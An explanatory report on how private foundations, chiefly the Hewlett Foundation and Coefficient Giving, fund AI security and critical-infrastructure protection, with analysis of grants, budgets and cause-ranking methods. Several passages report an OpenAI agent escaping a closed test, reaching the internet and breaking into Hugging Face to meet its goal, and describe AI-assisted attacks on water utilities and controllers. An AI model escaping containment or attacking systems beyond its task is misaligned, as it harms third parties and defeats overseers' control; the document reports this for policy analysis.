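# How Foundations Fund AI Security and the Protection of Critical Infrastructure

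## AI security, critical infrastructure and the part private foundations play

AI security means protecting AI systems from theft, tampering and misuse, and protecting other systems from attacks carried out with AI. Critical infrastructure means the systems daily life depends on, such as power, water, hospitals, communications and emergency services. Operators, governments and technology companies pay for most of the protection of these systems. Private foundations, which are charities that mainly give grants, usually from an endowment provided by one or a few donors, contribute much less. The case for foundation funding therefore depends on it paying for work that the larger funders leave out.

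### Three kinds of work under one heading

Funders often put different problems into a single programme. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, runs a fund that covers research on attackers who manipulate AI systems, criminals who misuse them, and plain failures of AI in hospitals, markets and energy grids, according to AISI's *Grants* page. These problems call for different expertise, and a grant for one may do nothing for the others.

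Securing AI systems themselves starts with protecting the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies the weights has the model and can remove its refusals to help with crime. Open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights, give some idea of what a theft would mean, because users can remove the safeguards and freely share copies that nobody can recall. AISI called this "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse", according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. Work on securing AI systems would include a project to stop a bribed employee from copying weights out of a data centre.

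People who never use an AI model may still have to defend their systems against AI-enabled attacks. Water plants and factories run on programmable logic controllers, small computers that read sensors and switch pumps and valves. Engineers call this kind of equipment operational technology. In *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (August 2026), five US federal agencies (the NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA) warned that attackers were finding controllers exposed to the internet and probing them with AI-written scripts. The scripts drew on public information about known flaws and were disguised as ordinary monitoring tools. The agencies judged that AI had reduced the expertise and time an attacker needed. One way to defend against such attacks is to help towns take their controllers off the open internet.

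AI systems can also cause harm that no attacker intended, a problem usually called AI safety. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing some of its most advanced models in a closed environment when an agent built on them got out, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. According to an OpenAI statement carried in FBC News' *OpenAI AI agent escapes test, hacks Hugging Face platform* (2026), the agent did this to try to meet the goal of its test. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that the agent took tens of thousands of automated actions over a weekend, and that Hugging Face at first did not know whose model was behind them. Better network isolation would have helped, but it would not explain why a model given a test breaks into another company's servers.

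### What AI could do by late 2026

The strongest public measurement is AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026). Zero Energy is a simulated company network with endpoint protection, a separate workstation for administrators and no deliberately planted way in. The models started with a connection to the network but no passwords, and had to obtain an administrator's credentials in the company's research domain. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts. Its fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, and AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would succeed. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

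Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that some of the conditions favoured the models. AISI had switched off their safeguards, no human defenders were watching, and a badly configured router let the models skip a stage of the attack. Peter Haigh, deputy technology chief at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, thought it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could on their own compromise some British company networks in the condition the centre commonly finds them, though he did not take the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation. The first judgement is more worrying for small operators, since few of them have the protections that Zero Energy had.

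Zero Energy contained no pumps or breakers, and the evidence on industrial systems is more limited. Frenos, a security company, asked ten models to plan attacks on simulated water and power systems. The best three produced workable plans in about 90% of attempts, and the best open-weight model did so in 36.2%, according to Yeni Şafak's *Study finds AI models plot infrastructure attacks in 90% of attempts*. Producing a plan does not show that a model could carry out the attack, and Frenos found that models sometimes left out essential steps or assumed access they did not have. In January 2026 attackers used Anthropic's Claude to locate the monitoring interfaces of a Mexican water utility but failed to reach its controls.

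In real incidents, AI has so far mostly made human attackers faster. Charl van der Walt, head of security research at Orange Cyberdefense, counted about 7,500 cyber extortion cases in the first nine months of 2026, more than in all of 2025. None of the cases his team analysed was a fully automated attack run by AI. His figures come from a Financial Times analysis summarised in Adevărul's *„Vom vedea pierderi de vieți omenești”*.

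How long that lasts depends partly on who can get the best models. The leading laboratories let only approved users access their models' strongest hacking abilities. But The Decoder reports that, in AISI's tests, open-weight models trail those laboratories' models on cyber tasks by only four to seven months. AISI cautioned that this gap does not predict whether open models will repeat the larger jumps of 2026. Haigh nonetheless expects open models comparable to the Astra series during 2027.

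On 27 August 2026, more than 100 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed an open letter on cyber defence. *Tech giants urge global response to AI cybersecurity threats* (Crellin, 2026) mentions AI models escaping from tests as background to the letter. The signatories warned of what Infosecurity Magazine called a "narrowing window". They said AI already helps defenders repair weaknesses that have accumulated over years, but that within months attackers everywhere will have more capable models too. The letter, OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, asks every organisation to treat its defences with the urgency of a live incident. It asks security companies to make AI tools usable for infrastructure operators and help install them, and governments to fund defence, beginning with essential services that lack staff or budget. It asks AI companies to provide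 model access, "significant funding", training and hands-on support.

Many of the signatories sell AI or security products, and their proposed remedy involves a good deal of both. That does not make their warning wrong, and AISI's December result supports the part about capability. The letter lists hospitals, water plants and open-source maintainers as needing help, but it contains no request to foundations.

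### Why the weakest defenders stay weak

The United States has about 152,000 public drinking water systems, many with very small staffs. A remote connection lets one employee watch a distant pump or a vendor diagnose a fault without traveling to the site. The same connection gives an attacker a way in, as Homeland Security Newswire's *How Hackers Attack Municipal Water Systems* explains. In late July 2026, attackers targeted the controllers of more than 30 water systems in Minnesota over two days. The city of Braham lost its well and treatment plant until operators restored them. Elsewhere, staff ran the equipment by hand, and officials reported that the water stayed safe, according to WaterWorld's *Cyberattacks targeting U.S. water systems prompt renewed focus on utility cybersecurity*.

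The failings are mostly basic. Hammer's *The Password Was Still the Factory Default* cites a 2024 finding by the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) that over 70% of the water systems it inspected were violating basic federal security requirements, with factory passwords left in place and one login for the whole staff. In SC Media's *Unspecified actors making AI-assisted attacks on critical infrastructure*, John Watters, who runs the security firm iCounter, described the typical recipient of a government warning as a utility with one IT person for everything from email to the treatment plant. He wants direct funding, shared detection tools and regional coordination. Watters sells security services, but the staffing problem he describes is real enough.

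Small towns struggle to pay for their own protection, partly because a security engineer costs about the same whether the salary is spread over two thousand water bills or two million. Part of the benefit also goes to people elsewhere, who don't pay for it. The five agencies believe that the attackers targeting Siemens controllers are testing and refining their methods on particular models of device. If so, a badly defended plant lets them practise for attacks on every other plant with the same equipment. A utility that secures itself denies them that practice but isn't paid for doing so. Economists call this an externality, and rural hospitals have one too. If an attack closes a hospital's emergency department, ambulances drive to the next hospital and patients there wait longer, but the first hospital doesn't bear that harm. An operator that considers only its own losses will spend less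 on security than its neighbours would want.

Shared software is an especially clear example of what economists call a public good. PHP is a free programming language behind about 70% of websites. Adevărul reports that in August 2026 American researchers used OpenAI and Google models to look for flaws in it, and that some of those they found were more than ten years old. A repair to PHP protects every site that installs it, including those whose owners contributed nothing, and one site's use of the repair leaves no less of it for the rest. Each owner therefore has a reason to wait for someone else to pay. A company that sells a product can include the cost of security in the price, but a free project often has only volunteers, who may not be paid to read the bug reports they receive. AI will eventually help, but at first it makes the problem worse, because a model can find flaws faster than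 a maintainer can check and repair them.

There is a sound argument for outside funding, but it applies to any outside funder, and the state usually provides public goods.

### Who else pays

A government grant body spends public money within a remit set by politicians or officials. AISI's Challenge Fund is a typical example. It opened in 2025 with grants of £50,000 to £200,000 for universities and non-profits. It normally pays monthly in arrears, against reports on agreed milestones, so a small charity may have to find the first salaries elsewhere. Public agencies can also spend on a scale that few charities attempt for one project. Two US research agencies planned $29.5 million in prizes for a contest to build AI that finds and repairs software flaws, and four AI companies each added over $1 million in credits for free use of their models. The contest finished in August 2025. The finalists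 found 54 of 70 planted flaws and patched 43, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Cyber Challenge Winners Revealed in DARPA's $4M Cybersecurity Showdown*.

Those credits are typical of company giving programmes, which donate cash, staff time and above all the company's own product. The sums can be very large, as with OpenAI's pledge of $1 billion in subsidised access and support. Such gifts go where the product is useful, but many operators also need more workers who understand the physical plant, as Axios' *OpenAI launches plan to protect critical infrastructure from AI cyberattacks* points out, and a model subscription does not provide them.

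Individual donors need no one else's approval and can decide in an afternoon. However, few employ anyone who could judge a proposal about controller firmware, and they may lose interest once the topic leaves the news. A private foundation often begins with such a donor's fortune, but the money now belongs to a charity that has a board and usually a professional staff, and is subject to separate tax and lobbying rules. An endowment also keeps producing income after the founder has lost interest or died.

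### What a foundation can and cannot do

In RealClearPolicy's *AI Governance Gap Needs Oversight*, Hewlett Foundation president Amber Miller argued that independent institutions offer expertise beholden to neither government nor industry, and that foundations can focus on the long term. Hewlett has a $100 million programme in this field. As a foundation president, Miller has an interest in making the case for philanthropy, which is a reason to examine where these advantages come from.

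An endowment lets a foundation make long-term and unpopular bets. Without elections or quarterly earnings forcing it to show quick results, it can spend years training people who understand both pumps and computer networks, or pay for research on a threat that voters and customers find far-fetched. The same freedom also protects bad bets, because a foundation can be wrong for a decade without being voted out or losing market share.

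Independent criticism is the work that AI companies and the federal government are least suited to fund. A researcher who depends on OpenAI for a salary or model access has reason to soften criticism of how its agent got loose, as does one who lives on federal grants when writing about federal policy. Blunt criticism therefore needs funding from outside both. Foundations can provide it, but their grantees will hesitate to criticise them.

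AI companies can come together well without a foundation when they agree. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the August letter together without a charity to introduce them, and OpenAI gathered 300 security leaders at its own headquarters to launch its access programme. A neutral host matters more when the host would otherwise be a party to the argument, for instance over how much AI companies should pay towards defending water plants, or when a utility would rather not describe its failures in front of its regulator.

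Foundations can pay for the research behind better security rules for utilities, but only governments can enact and enforce those rules. During the Biden administration, the EPA tried to require water utilities to take basic security measures, then withdrew the policy after states and industry groups challenged it in court, according to *AI is making critical infrastructure easier to attack* (Sabin, 2026).

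Foundations also cannot replace public budgets, and Sabin reports recent cuts to federal cybersecurity resources in the United States. A one-time grant programme of $100 million, divided equally among the country's 152,000 public water systems, would give each about $660, which would not pay for even a month of the engineer they lack. The same sum would go much further on things that every system can share, such as a detection tool or a fix to common software, though each utility would still need someone with the time to install them.

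## How the Hewlett Foundation arrived at its $100 million security programme

The Hewlett Foundation plans to give its $100 million to universities, think tanks and civil society groups, so a water utility is unlikely to get a grant to hire an engineer it needs. Hewlett settled on this plan over about fifteen months. In April 2025 it rehired a former programme director to look for new areas of work. It began a round of trial grants that autumn, and its board approved a strategy in July 2026.

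The Hewlett Foundation has about $14 billion in assets, so it can afford to experiment. Bill Hewlett, co-founder of the computer company Hewlett-Packard, set it up in 1966. According to Inside Philanthropy's *William and Flora Hewlett Foundation* (2026), it awarded $631 million in 2024 for causes that include education, climate, the performing arts and reproductive health.

### A new president and a returning director

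Larry Kramer, Hewlett's president since 2012, stepped down at the end of 2023. Beaty (2023) reported for the Associated Press that Kramer thought a leader needs ten years to get anything done and should not stay beyond fifteen. Amber Miller, a physicist, now runs the foundation. Hewlett's earlier security programme, the Cyber Initiative, was also due to finish in 2023, so Miller inherited a decade of contacts in the field but no current programme.

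In April 2025 Miller brought back Eli Sugarman, who had once directed the Cyber Initiative. Sugarman had since been a vice-president at the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's decisions about what users may post. He had also worked on AI and cybersecurity at the Special Competitive Studies Project, a Schmidt philanthropy, according to the Hewlett Foundation's biography, *Eli Sugarman*. He was hired to help Miller run a budget called Special Projects and, the foundation announced at the time, to explore new areas. Given Sugarman's background, Miller probably expected security to be one of them.

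The Hewlett Foundation reserves a Special Projects budget each year for work outside its permanent programmes. Those programmes have written strategies and a theory of change, an account of how the grants should lead to the intended result. Special Projects grants need neither, according to the foundation's *Special Projects* page. The budget has supported National Public Radio and a scholarly edition of documents on the ratification of the US Constitution. It also pays for exploring possible new initiatives, and suits this well because staff can try a subject before they have a full plan for it. But without a stated goal, it is hard to say that a grant failed.

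### What exploratory grants can tell a funder

An exploratory grant pays for both useful work and information. Before entering a field, a foundation wants to know whether capable people want to do the work, what a decent project costs, who else is funding it, and whether officials or operators take notice of the results. It can learn little of this from reading reports. Inviting proposals is a quick way to learn some of it, since a thin batch of ideas is a bad sign, and within the first year of a grant the foundation can see whether the recipient is able to hire. Finding out whether the finished work changes anything takes much longer.

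Starting with exploratory grants reduces the expected waste only if the foundation is willing to stop. Suppose it sees an even chance that a $100 million programme would achieve nothing. If it commits the whole sum at once, the expected waste is $50 million. If it spends $10 million first and can reliably tell from the results whether the field is hopeless, it loses only that $10 million in the bad case, so the expected waste falls to $5 million. In practice, the results of early grants are much less clear. A foundation that would go ahead whatever it learned avoids none of the waste, although the early grants may still help it choose better recipients.

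The timing of Hewlett's grants suggests that it learned more about recipients than about results before committing $100 million. The Hewlett Foundation (2026) announced its first $10 million of exploratory grants in February 2026. One of the two largest publicised grants had started the previous October, and its main product is due by October 2027. When the board approved the strategy in July 2026, it could have seen proposals, staffing plans and perhaps some early findings from that grant, but not finished work. Hewlett also planned another $10 million of exploratory grants for the rest of 2026, after the board's decision. These can still influence where the $100 million goes, but they come too late to inform the decision to enter the field.

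Committing early can be defended. Shevin and Johnson (2026), in *Funders Must Rethink How to Lead Through Tech-Inflected Uncertainty*, argue that grantmakers rely on fixed goals, long-term plans and if-then reasoning that suit a more predictable world. They want funders to adapt alongside the organisations they support, instead of treating uncertainty as a problem to solve first. On that view, waiting until late 2027 for final reports on questions asked in 2025 would be a poor use of two years, particularly when AI models improve as quickly as they did in 2026. But Hewlett then has to be willing to change course after the announcement, when it will have staff, grantees and a public promise to consider.

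### The first thirteen recipients

Hewlett has named thirteen recipients from the first round. The two largest publicised grants were $2.5 million each, together making up half of the $10 million.

One grant went to the Hoover Institution, a policy research centre at Stanford University, to launch a Tech Futures Lab. The lab will study strategic technological surprise, such as an advance by China that leaves the United States at a disadvantage before officials notice it. Researchers, investors, executives and government leaders will work through scenarios and war games, and the lab will then publish assessments of what might happen and what to do about it. According to the Hoover Institution, Amy Zegart and Herbert Lin will lead the lab with help from Maria Langan-Riekhof, who once ran the CIA's Red Cell, a unit set up to challenge the agency's assumptions. The grant also supports Tech Track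 II, a yearly meeting of officials, technology executives and academics. Hoover's announcement gives no end date for the grant.

Zegart complains that fear, herd thinking and "evidence-free conjecture" drive much of the debate about technology risk. Scenario exercises are also conjecture, though more disciplined. The most useful thing the lab promises is probably its indicators, signs that a particular risk is growing, because people can check later whether they gave any warning.

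Vanderbilt University's Institute of National Security received the other $2.5 million, for the two years from 1 October 2025 to 1 October 2027. The main project is the Synthetic Information Filtering Testbed, or SIFT, which deals with AI-written propaganda. Vanderbilt says researchers will use AI to generate messages like those of a hostile influence campaign, try to detect them among genuine online conversations, and look for the patterns and networks behind large campaigns. Because the researchers know which messages are fake, they should be able to measure how many a detector catches and how many real people it wrongly flags. A detector that does well on these messages may still miss those that a foreign agency generates with a different model. The rest of the grant is flexible funding for other national security problems as they arise. Vanderbilt does not say how much goes to each part.

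The Hewlett Foundation (2026) listed the eleven other recipients in an April press release but did not give amounts. Most are policy institutes: the AI Now Institute, the Aspen Institute, the Atlantic Council, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, the Council on Foreign Relations, the Institute for Security and Technology, Observer Research Foundation America and RAND. The other three are Georgetown University, the Global Network Initiative and Sentinel Bio. If Hoover's and Vanderbilt's grants came out of the $10 million, these eleven shared at most $5 million, an average of about $450,000 each. That would pay for two or three researchers for a year.

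Hewlett already knew several of the first-round grantees well. RAND and Carnegie received money from its Cyber Initiative in 2014, according to Inside Philanthropy's *It's the One Big Foundation Taking on Cybersecurity Threats*. Hewlett's grants database lists a $1 million award to the Institute for Security and Technology over two years from June 2022. Sugarman sits on that institute's board and belongs to the Aspen Institute's Global Cybersecurity Group. Such ties are common in a small field and do not show favouritism, but they limit what Hewlett could learn from the first round. A foundation that funds the same organisations again may learn about a new subject, but it learns less about people it has never met. Inside Philanthropy says Hewlett mostly chooses its own grantees through relationships and has no open application process, and it advises newcomers to find an introduction. A good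 engineer at a rural electricity cooperative could easily be outside that network.

The purpose of the money is also somewhat unclear. Miller said in almost identical statements for the two large grants that such institutions could help tackle vulnerabilities in critical infrastructure. In an April article for RealClearPolicy, she described the work as preventing technological surprise and building defences against a large-scale cyberattack. Yet neither Hoover nor Vanderbilt describes any specific project on power, water or hospital systems, and SIFT is about persuasion. Vanderbilt's flexible money could pay for work on cyberattacks. Hewlett's descriptions are consistent because it also counts the "information ecosystem" as critical infrastructure. But a detector for fake political messages would not have helped the town of Braham when it lost its well, and readers who take "critical infrastructure"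 to mean pumps and substations will overestimate how much of the first $10 million went to them.

### Three priorities and three tests

Hewlett announced the Emerging Technology and Security Initiative at the Aspen Security Forum on 16 July 2026. Its first priority is to protect critical infrastructure from AI-enabled threats, in the United States and abroad. The second is to reduce the security weaknesses that new technologies create, beginning with biotechnology and quantum computing. For example, AI could help someone without much training make a dangerous pathogen, and a large enough quantum computer could break much of the encryption now in use. The third is global governance, which involves helping US states, allied governments and others write rules and norms for these technologies.

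The Hewlett Foundation also gave some idea of how it will choose projects. It wants empirically grounded work on near-term solutions to problems that deserve more attention from philanthropy. The awards so far meet these three criteria unevenly.

SIFT clearly meets the near-term test, since outside researchers should have a working testbed by October 2027. Hoover's lab meets it less clearly, because it starts work now but studies how technologies might develop in unexpected ways, which could be many years off. Hewlett favours near-term problems, though whether funders should do so is disputed.

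The best example of empirical work is a $3.4 million grant that Hewlett awarded on 12 September, after the July announcement, to Stephen Turner and colleagues at the University of Virginia. They will study whether AI models help beginners do laboratory biology. AI companies and governments judge this risk largely from benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, but a model can score well on them without helping a novice much in the laboratory. The team plans to recruit about 150 students and randomly assign them to write or correct laboratory instructions with either a leading AI model or only a web search. A company, Signature Science, will score the instructions and try to carry them out with harmless organisms, without knowing which group wrote them. The team will also test whether it can remove risky knowledge from a model without making the model less useful for other purposes,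 according to UVA School of Data Science's *Hewlett Foundation Awards $3.4M to Study AI and Biosecurity Risks*.

Random assignment and blind scoring make this a much stronger design than asking experts what they think. Hewlett deserves some credit for funding a study that could count against its initiative's own premises. If the students with AI do no better than those without it, one of the dangers Hewlett worries about is smaller than it looks, at least for people of that skill level using the models in the trial.

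Neglect is the hardest of the three tests to apply because it depends on how narrowly one defines the subject. According to the Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants*, the AI Now Institute also received $500,000 from Humanity AI, a philanthropic collaboration, so AI policy research has other donors. One shared recipient does not show that philanthropy covers the whole field, and AI Now may do different work for each funder. Neglect is more plausible for industrial controllers than for Washington policy institutes, but policy institutes dominate Hewlett's first list.

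### What $20 million a year allows

The programme's $100 million over five years averages $20 million a year, which is about 3% of what Hewlett awarded in 2024 and less than the $29.5 million planned for the US software-repair contest. On one day in June 2026, the Hewlett Foundation (2026) announced $19 million for three civic organisations, nearly as much as the security programme's yearly average.

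An equal split would give each of the three priorities about $6.7 million a year. Dividing each priority again among AI, biotechnology and quantum computing leaves nine portions of about $2.2 million. If a researcher costs $200,000 a year with overheads, each portion pays for eleven people to cover the whole world. Hewlett is unlikely to divide the money so evenly, and some of the nine combinations matter much less than others. Even so, the initiative can't do everything in its announcement at a useful scale. A serious programme on power and water would leave room for only modest work on quantum computing, and vice versa.

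Larger grants use up the budget quickly. The Vanderbilt grant costs $1.25 million a year, so the average annual budget of $20 million would fund sixteen projects of that size at once. The Virginia award equals 17% of that annual budget. Virtual Routes, a cybersecurity education and research group with a European fellowship programme, has also received $1.25 million over three years, according to Virtual Routes' *The Emerging Technology and Security Observatory*. The money is for setting up an observatory for emerging technology and security. Neither Virginia nor Virtual Routes makes clear whether its award belongs to the second exploratory round or to the initiative. If both came from the second round, they would take up almost half of its $10 million.

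With this budget, Hewlett could pay for perhaps a dozen strong teams, a few good experiments and many meetings. It could also develop a shared tool for utilities, but governments, companies or the utilities themselves would have to pay to install it.

### Whether government and industry leave a gap

Miller made the case for this in the RealClearPolicy article. She argues that much of America's infrastructure is scattered, vulnerable and short of money, and that AI adds to the danger just as hostile states have shown they can exploit it. Because government moves slowly and industry moves fast, she says, neither can close the gap alone. Enthusiasts and doomsayers dominate the public debate and drown out what she calls the "triple middle": people worried about jobs and the cost of living, voters tired of ideological fights, and the regions that depend on factories and farms. She argues that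 independent institutions can bring these sides together, and that philanthropy can help develop tools communities can use to defend themselves.

Miller wrote in April that AI tools could "today" take over hospitals, destroy crucial power grids and cripple air traffic control, which went beyond the public evidence. Three months earlier, attackers using Claude had failed to reach a Mexican water utility's controls. AISI's December result gives her claim some support, but only for company networks without physical equipment. She did not really need such a strong claim to make her argument, because the Minnesota attacks showed how easily small water systems can lose control of their equipment.

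The claim that neither government nor industry can close the gap alone is hard to disprove, so it doesn't establish much. Government does pay for some of this research. The US Department of Energy is funding work to protect the AI that detects faults in the electricity grid, according to the University of Arkansas' *DOE Funds U of A Research to Safeguard the AI* (2026). People close to industry are active too. In October 2026 Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser at the White House, announced on the website of the venture capital firm a16z a nonprofit for small cities, schools, hospitals and other public institutions. It will offer them AI and security tools, hands-on support and training, according to her *Introducing Securing America’s Infrastructure Foundation* (2026). Miller could fairly reply that both efforts fall short, but that doesn't show that $20 million a year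 from a foundation would make the difference, since government and industry fall short on most large problems. For its money to make the difference, Hewlett needs tasks that government and industry leave undone and that cost roughly what it has to spend.

Some of its projects look like that. The Virginia trial is the kind of independent check that AI companies are badly placed to fund, and the governance priority could benefit from a neutral host. The argument is weakest for the priority Hewlett lists first, because small utilities mainly lack money and staff, which independent expertise does not provide.

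Independence also has to be assessed for each recipient. The Hoover Institution announced that the National Science Foundation, a federal agency, is backing its separate SECURE initiative on research security. Tech Track II aims to deepen cooperation between officials and technology executives and to reinforce American advantages. Having several funders may leave Hoover freer than relying on one, and closeness to officials may help its advice reach them. But these ties put Hoover in a different position from an institute that lives on foundation grants and criticises both government and industry, and Hewlett uses the same argument about independence to justify funding both kinds of organisation.

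Hewlett had used much the same reasoning before, calling itself a neutral player, unlike government or industry, in its account of the Cyber Initiative. The central argument for the new programme therefore did not come from the exploratory grants of 2025 and 2026, though they may have affected which technologies and recipients the programme covers.

### The split and the measures of success

The July announcement does not divide the $100 million among the three priorities or state how Hewlett will judge success. Its wording suggests, but does not confirm, that the second $10 million of exploratory grants is on top of that total.

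Some of this planning may have been unfinished. That summer Hewlett advertised for someone to run the initiative, at a salary of $360,000 to $400,000. The foundation's *Head of Emerging Technology and Security Initiative* notice lists duties that include mapping the field, finding promising people who get too little attention, helping to shape a learning agenda, and assessing the strategy's impact. The new head can also propose changes of direction. One might expect exploratory grants to map the field before a board commits $100 million, so the first round evidently left much of this work for later. However, a new head who inherited a fixed list of grantees would have little use for the findings.

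Outsiders will be able to work out part of the split by adding up entries in Hewlett's grants database as they appear. The database can show an award's amount, date, length and type of support, as it does for the Institute for Security and Technology. Outsiders will have to decide whether a project like SIFT counts as infrastructure, which could change the totals considerably. Measures of success are more urgent, because they are much less useful if Hewlett chooses them after seeing the results.

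## How funders compare problems by scale, neglect and cost-effectiveness

Hewlett wants to fund problems that philanthropy neglects. Other funders try to measure neglect and combine it with other estimates, so they can compare a grant for water security with one for malaria nets and choose whichever does more good per dollar. Several of these funders have ties to effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and calculation to decide how to do the most good.

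### The good done by an extra dollar

Nobody can look up how much good an extra dollar would do to prevent the theft of AI models, so these funders split the question into three parts that they hope are easier to estimate. Coefficient Giving, the largest funder of AI safety, devised the approach. The careers charity 80,000 Hours later developed a quantitative version in *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*.

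Scale is the good that would come from solving the whole problem. Tractability, which 80,000 Hours calls solvability, is the share of the problem that people would solve if they doubled the resources going into it. Neglectedness is how little others already spend. A grant of $1 million doubles the resources of a field that spends $1 million a year, and makes almost no difference to one that spends $10 billion. The essay *Against neglectedness* writes out the formula as three ratios:

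Good done per extra dollar = (good done ÷ % of the problem solved) × (% of the problem solved ÷ % increase in resources) × (% increase in resources ÷ extra dollar)

The formula is true by definition because its middle quantities cancel. It helps only if people can estimate its three parts better than they could guess the answer directly.

80,000 Hours doesn't expect much precision from these comparisons. It scores each factor in points, where two extra points mean ten times as much, and adds the scores together. If two problems differ by four points, a factor of 100, its staff are reasonably confident that the higher-scoring one is the better choice. They treat a gap of three points, about a factor of 30, as a close call.

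### A water grant against a model-security grant

This table compares a $1 million grant to protect small water systems with a $1 million grant to stop thieves from copying model weights. All the numbers in it are invented.

| Invented input | Water security | Model security |
|---|---|---|
| Expected harm per year | $2 billion | $5 billion |
| Current spending per year | $200 million | $100 million |
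| Share of the problem solved by doubling spending | 20% | 10% |
| Increase in spending from the grant | 0.5% | 1% |
| Share of the problem the grant solves | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Harm the grant prevents | $2 million | $5 million |

On these estimates, the model security grant is two and a half times as good as the water grant. The $5 billion of expected harm from model theft is $500 billion of damage multiplied by a 1% yearly chance that a theft causes it. If the chance is 0.2%, the expected harm falls to $1 billion and the grant prevents only $1 million of it, which makes the water grant twice as good. The water grant is the better choice whenever the chance is below 0.4%.

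A decade without such a theft would give a funder almost no evidence about whether the annual chance is above or below 0.4%. That would happen about 90% of the time if the chance were 1% a year, and about 98% of the time if it were 0.2%.

The main objection to ranking causes by calculation is that estimates for rare events are weak. A funder who already prefers model security can choose an estimate of 1%, get the desired answer and present a personal judgement as if it were a calculated result. 80,000 Hours concedes that different assumptions can greatly change the conclusion, and that an incomplete model can mislead people who would have done better with common sense.

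Defenders reply that a funder choosing between these two grants has to estimate the probability anyway, and that writing it down lets other people challenge it. In the example, two people who disagree about the grants can at least see that they disagree about whether the chance is above 0.4%. GiveWell (2017), which recommends charities mostly in global health, says it builds such models to compare programmes and to make sure it has thought through the relevant issues, and it doesn't choose on the estimates alone. Those are good reasons to do the calculation, but they don't justify moving $100 million from water to model security just because the estimate for model security is higher.

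The method can also mislead if an analyst counts spending inconsistently. Suppose AI companies already spend another $900 million a year guarding their own models. If the analyst adds this to the $100 million of current spending but leaves the 10% in the next row unchanged, the estimated value of the grant will fall tenfold and water will rank higher, although only the accounting has changed. The 10% has to rise too, because doubling $1 billion of spending should solve more of the problem than doubling $100 million. 80,000 Hours usually counts only the money that people spend deliberately on a problem, and allows for other spending when it scores solvability.

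The formula also assumes that solving a tenth of a problem does roughly a tenth of the good. *Against neglectedness* points out that work on some problems does almost no good until the last part is finished. Model security is partly like this, because a thief needs only one way into a data centre, so closing nine out of ten entry points may not help much. Protecting one town's water plant, however, helps that town even if neighbouring towns leave theirs unprotected.

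*Evaluation frameworks*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that donors mostly choose between particular projects, so they can often skip the three factors and estimate each project's effect directly. A foundation reviewing a utility's proposal should ask what the utility will install and who will maintain it. The three factors are more useful earlier, when the foundation is deciding which proposals to look for.

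### How Coefficient Giving applies the method to AI

Coefficient Giving, known as Open Philanthropy until November 2025, mainly gives away the Facebook fortune of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. Its staff research and recommend grants, and Good Ventures, the couple's foundation, pays for most of them. Coefficient Giving's *Strategic Cause Selection* (2025) uses the same three factors but calls scale "importance". To illustrate neglect, it compares cancer with tuberculosis. Cancer kills about eight times as many people but gets about 100 times as much research money, or roughly twelve times as much per death.

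Over the past decade, Coefficient has put more weight on importance and somewhat less on tractability, which its staff found hard to predict. The strict formula simply multiplies the factors, which leaves no room for weights, so Coefficient evidently uses them to guide its judgement. The change favours AI catastrophes over insecure pumps, because a vast and poorly understood danger ranks higher when its size counts for more and doubts about whether anyone can do anything about it count for less.

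Coefficient investigates a possible cause in stages. Staff begin with interviews and background reading. If the cause still looks good, they write a full literature review, outline a strategy and sometimes make exploratory grants, as Hewlett did. Coefficient hires someone to lead a fund only after this work, and it stays out of some areas if it can't find the right person. Hewlett, by contrast, was still advertising for a head of its security initiative in the summer its board approved the strategy.

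Coefficient Giving says it judges individual grants against a numerical bar. Staff divide a grant's estimated value, mostly in gains to health or income, by its cost, and the result had to reach about 2,000 in Coefficient's own units. Coefficient lowered the bar to 1,000 in 2026, according to *Coefficient Giving just gave GiveWell $1 billion* (2026). One would expect a funder with more money to give to lower its bar, since it has to fund less cost-effective grants as well.

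Coefficient Giving's AI grants seem to involve much less arithmetic. In *Request for Proposals*, its open call for AI governance projects, staff promised to judge applications "holistically". They considered whether the plan could plausibly reduce the risk of catastrophe, the applicant's record and judgement, and what could go wrong. They also considered cost-effectiveness, by which they meant whether the budget was reasonable for the work. The three factors help explain why Coefficient funds AI projects at all, but its staff choose among applicants much as programme officers at other foundations do.

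Berger and Oehlsen describe three aims for the grants in *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*. Visibility means knowing what AI systems can do and how fast they are improving, for instance through tests of hacking ability such as Cybench. Safeguards are technical and policy measures against the worst outcomes, including security to stop dangerous models from leaking and methods for controlling a model that tries to evade its overseers. Capacity means having enough trained people and capable organisations.

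All three aims concern the most serious risks: catastrophic misuse, loss of control over AI, and upheaval fast enough to set off an international crisis. A broken well in one Minnesota town is too small a problem to qualify, but a tool that makes software safer everywhere might. Coefficient has supported Theorem, a start-up that develops ways to prove mathematically that AI-written code works as intended.

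After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI let outside investigators work on its premises for six days. One of them was the chief scientist of Redwood Research, a safeguards grantee that had received about $36.6 million from Coefficient the previous November, according to TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*. That expertise had to be funded before the incident, so a funder who waited for proof of the danger would have been too late.

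Coefficient's favourite example of capacity is MATS, a programme that pairs new researchers with experienced mentors. After a $250,000 grant in 2019, its first cohort had five fellows. According to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), MATS now takes around 100 at a time and reports that over 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security. But MATS now accepts only 4–7% of applicants, and people that able and keen might have entered the field without it, so the 80% overstates what the grants achieved.

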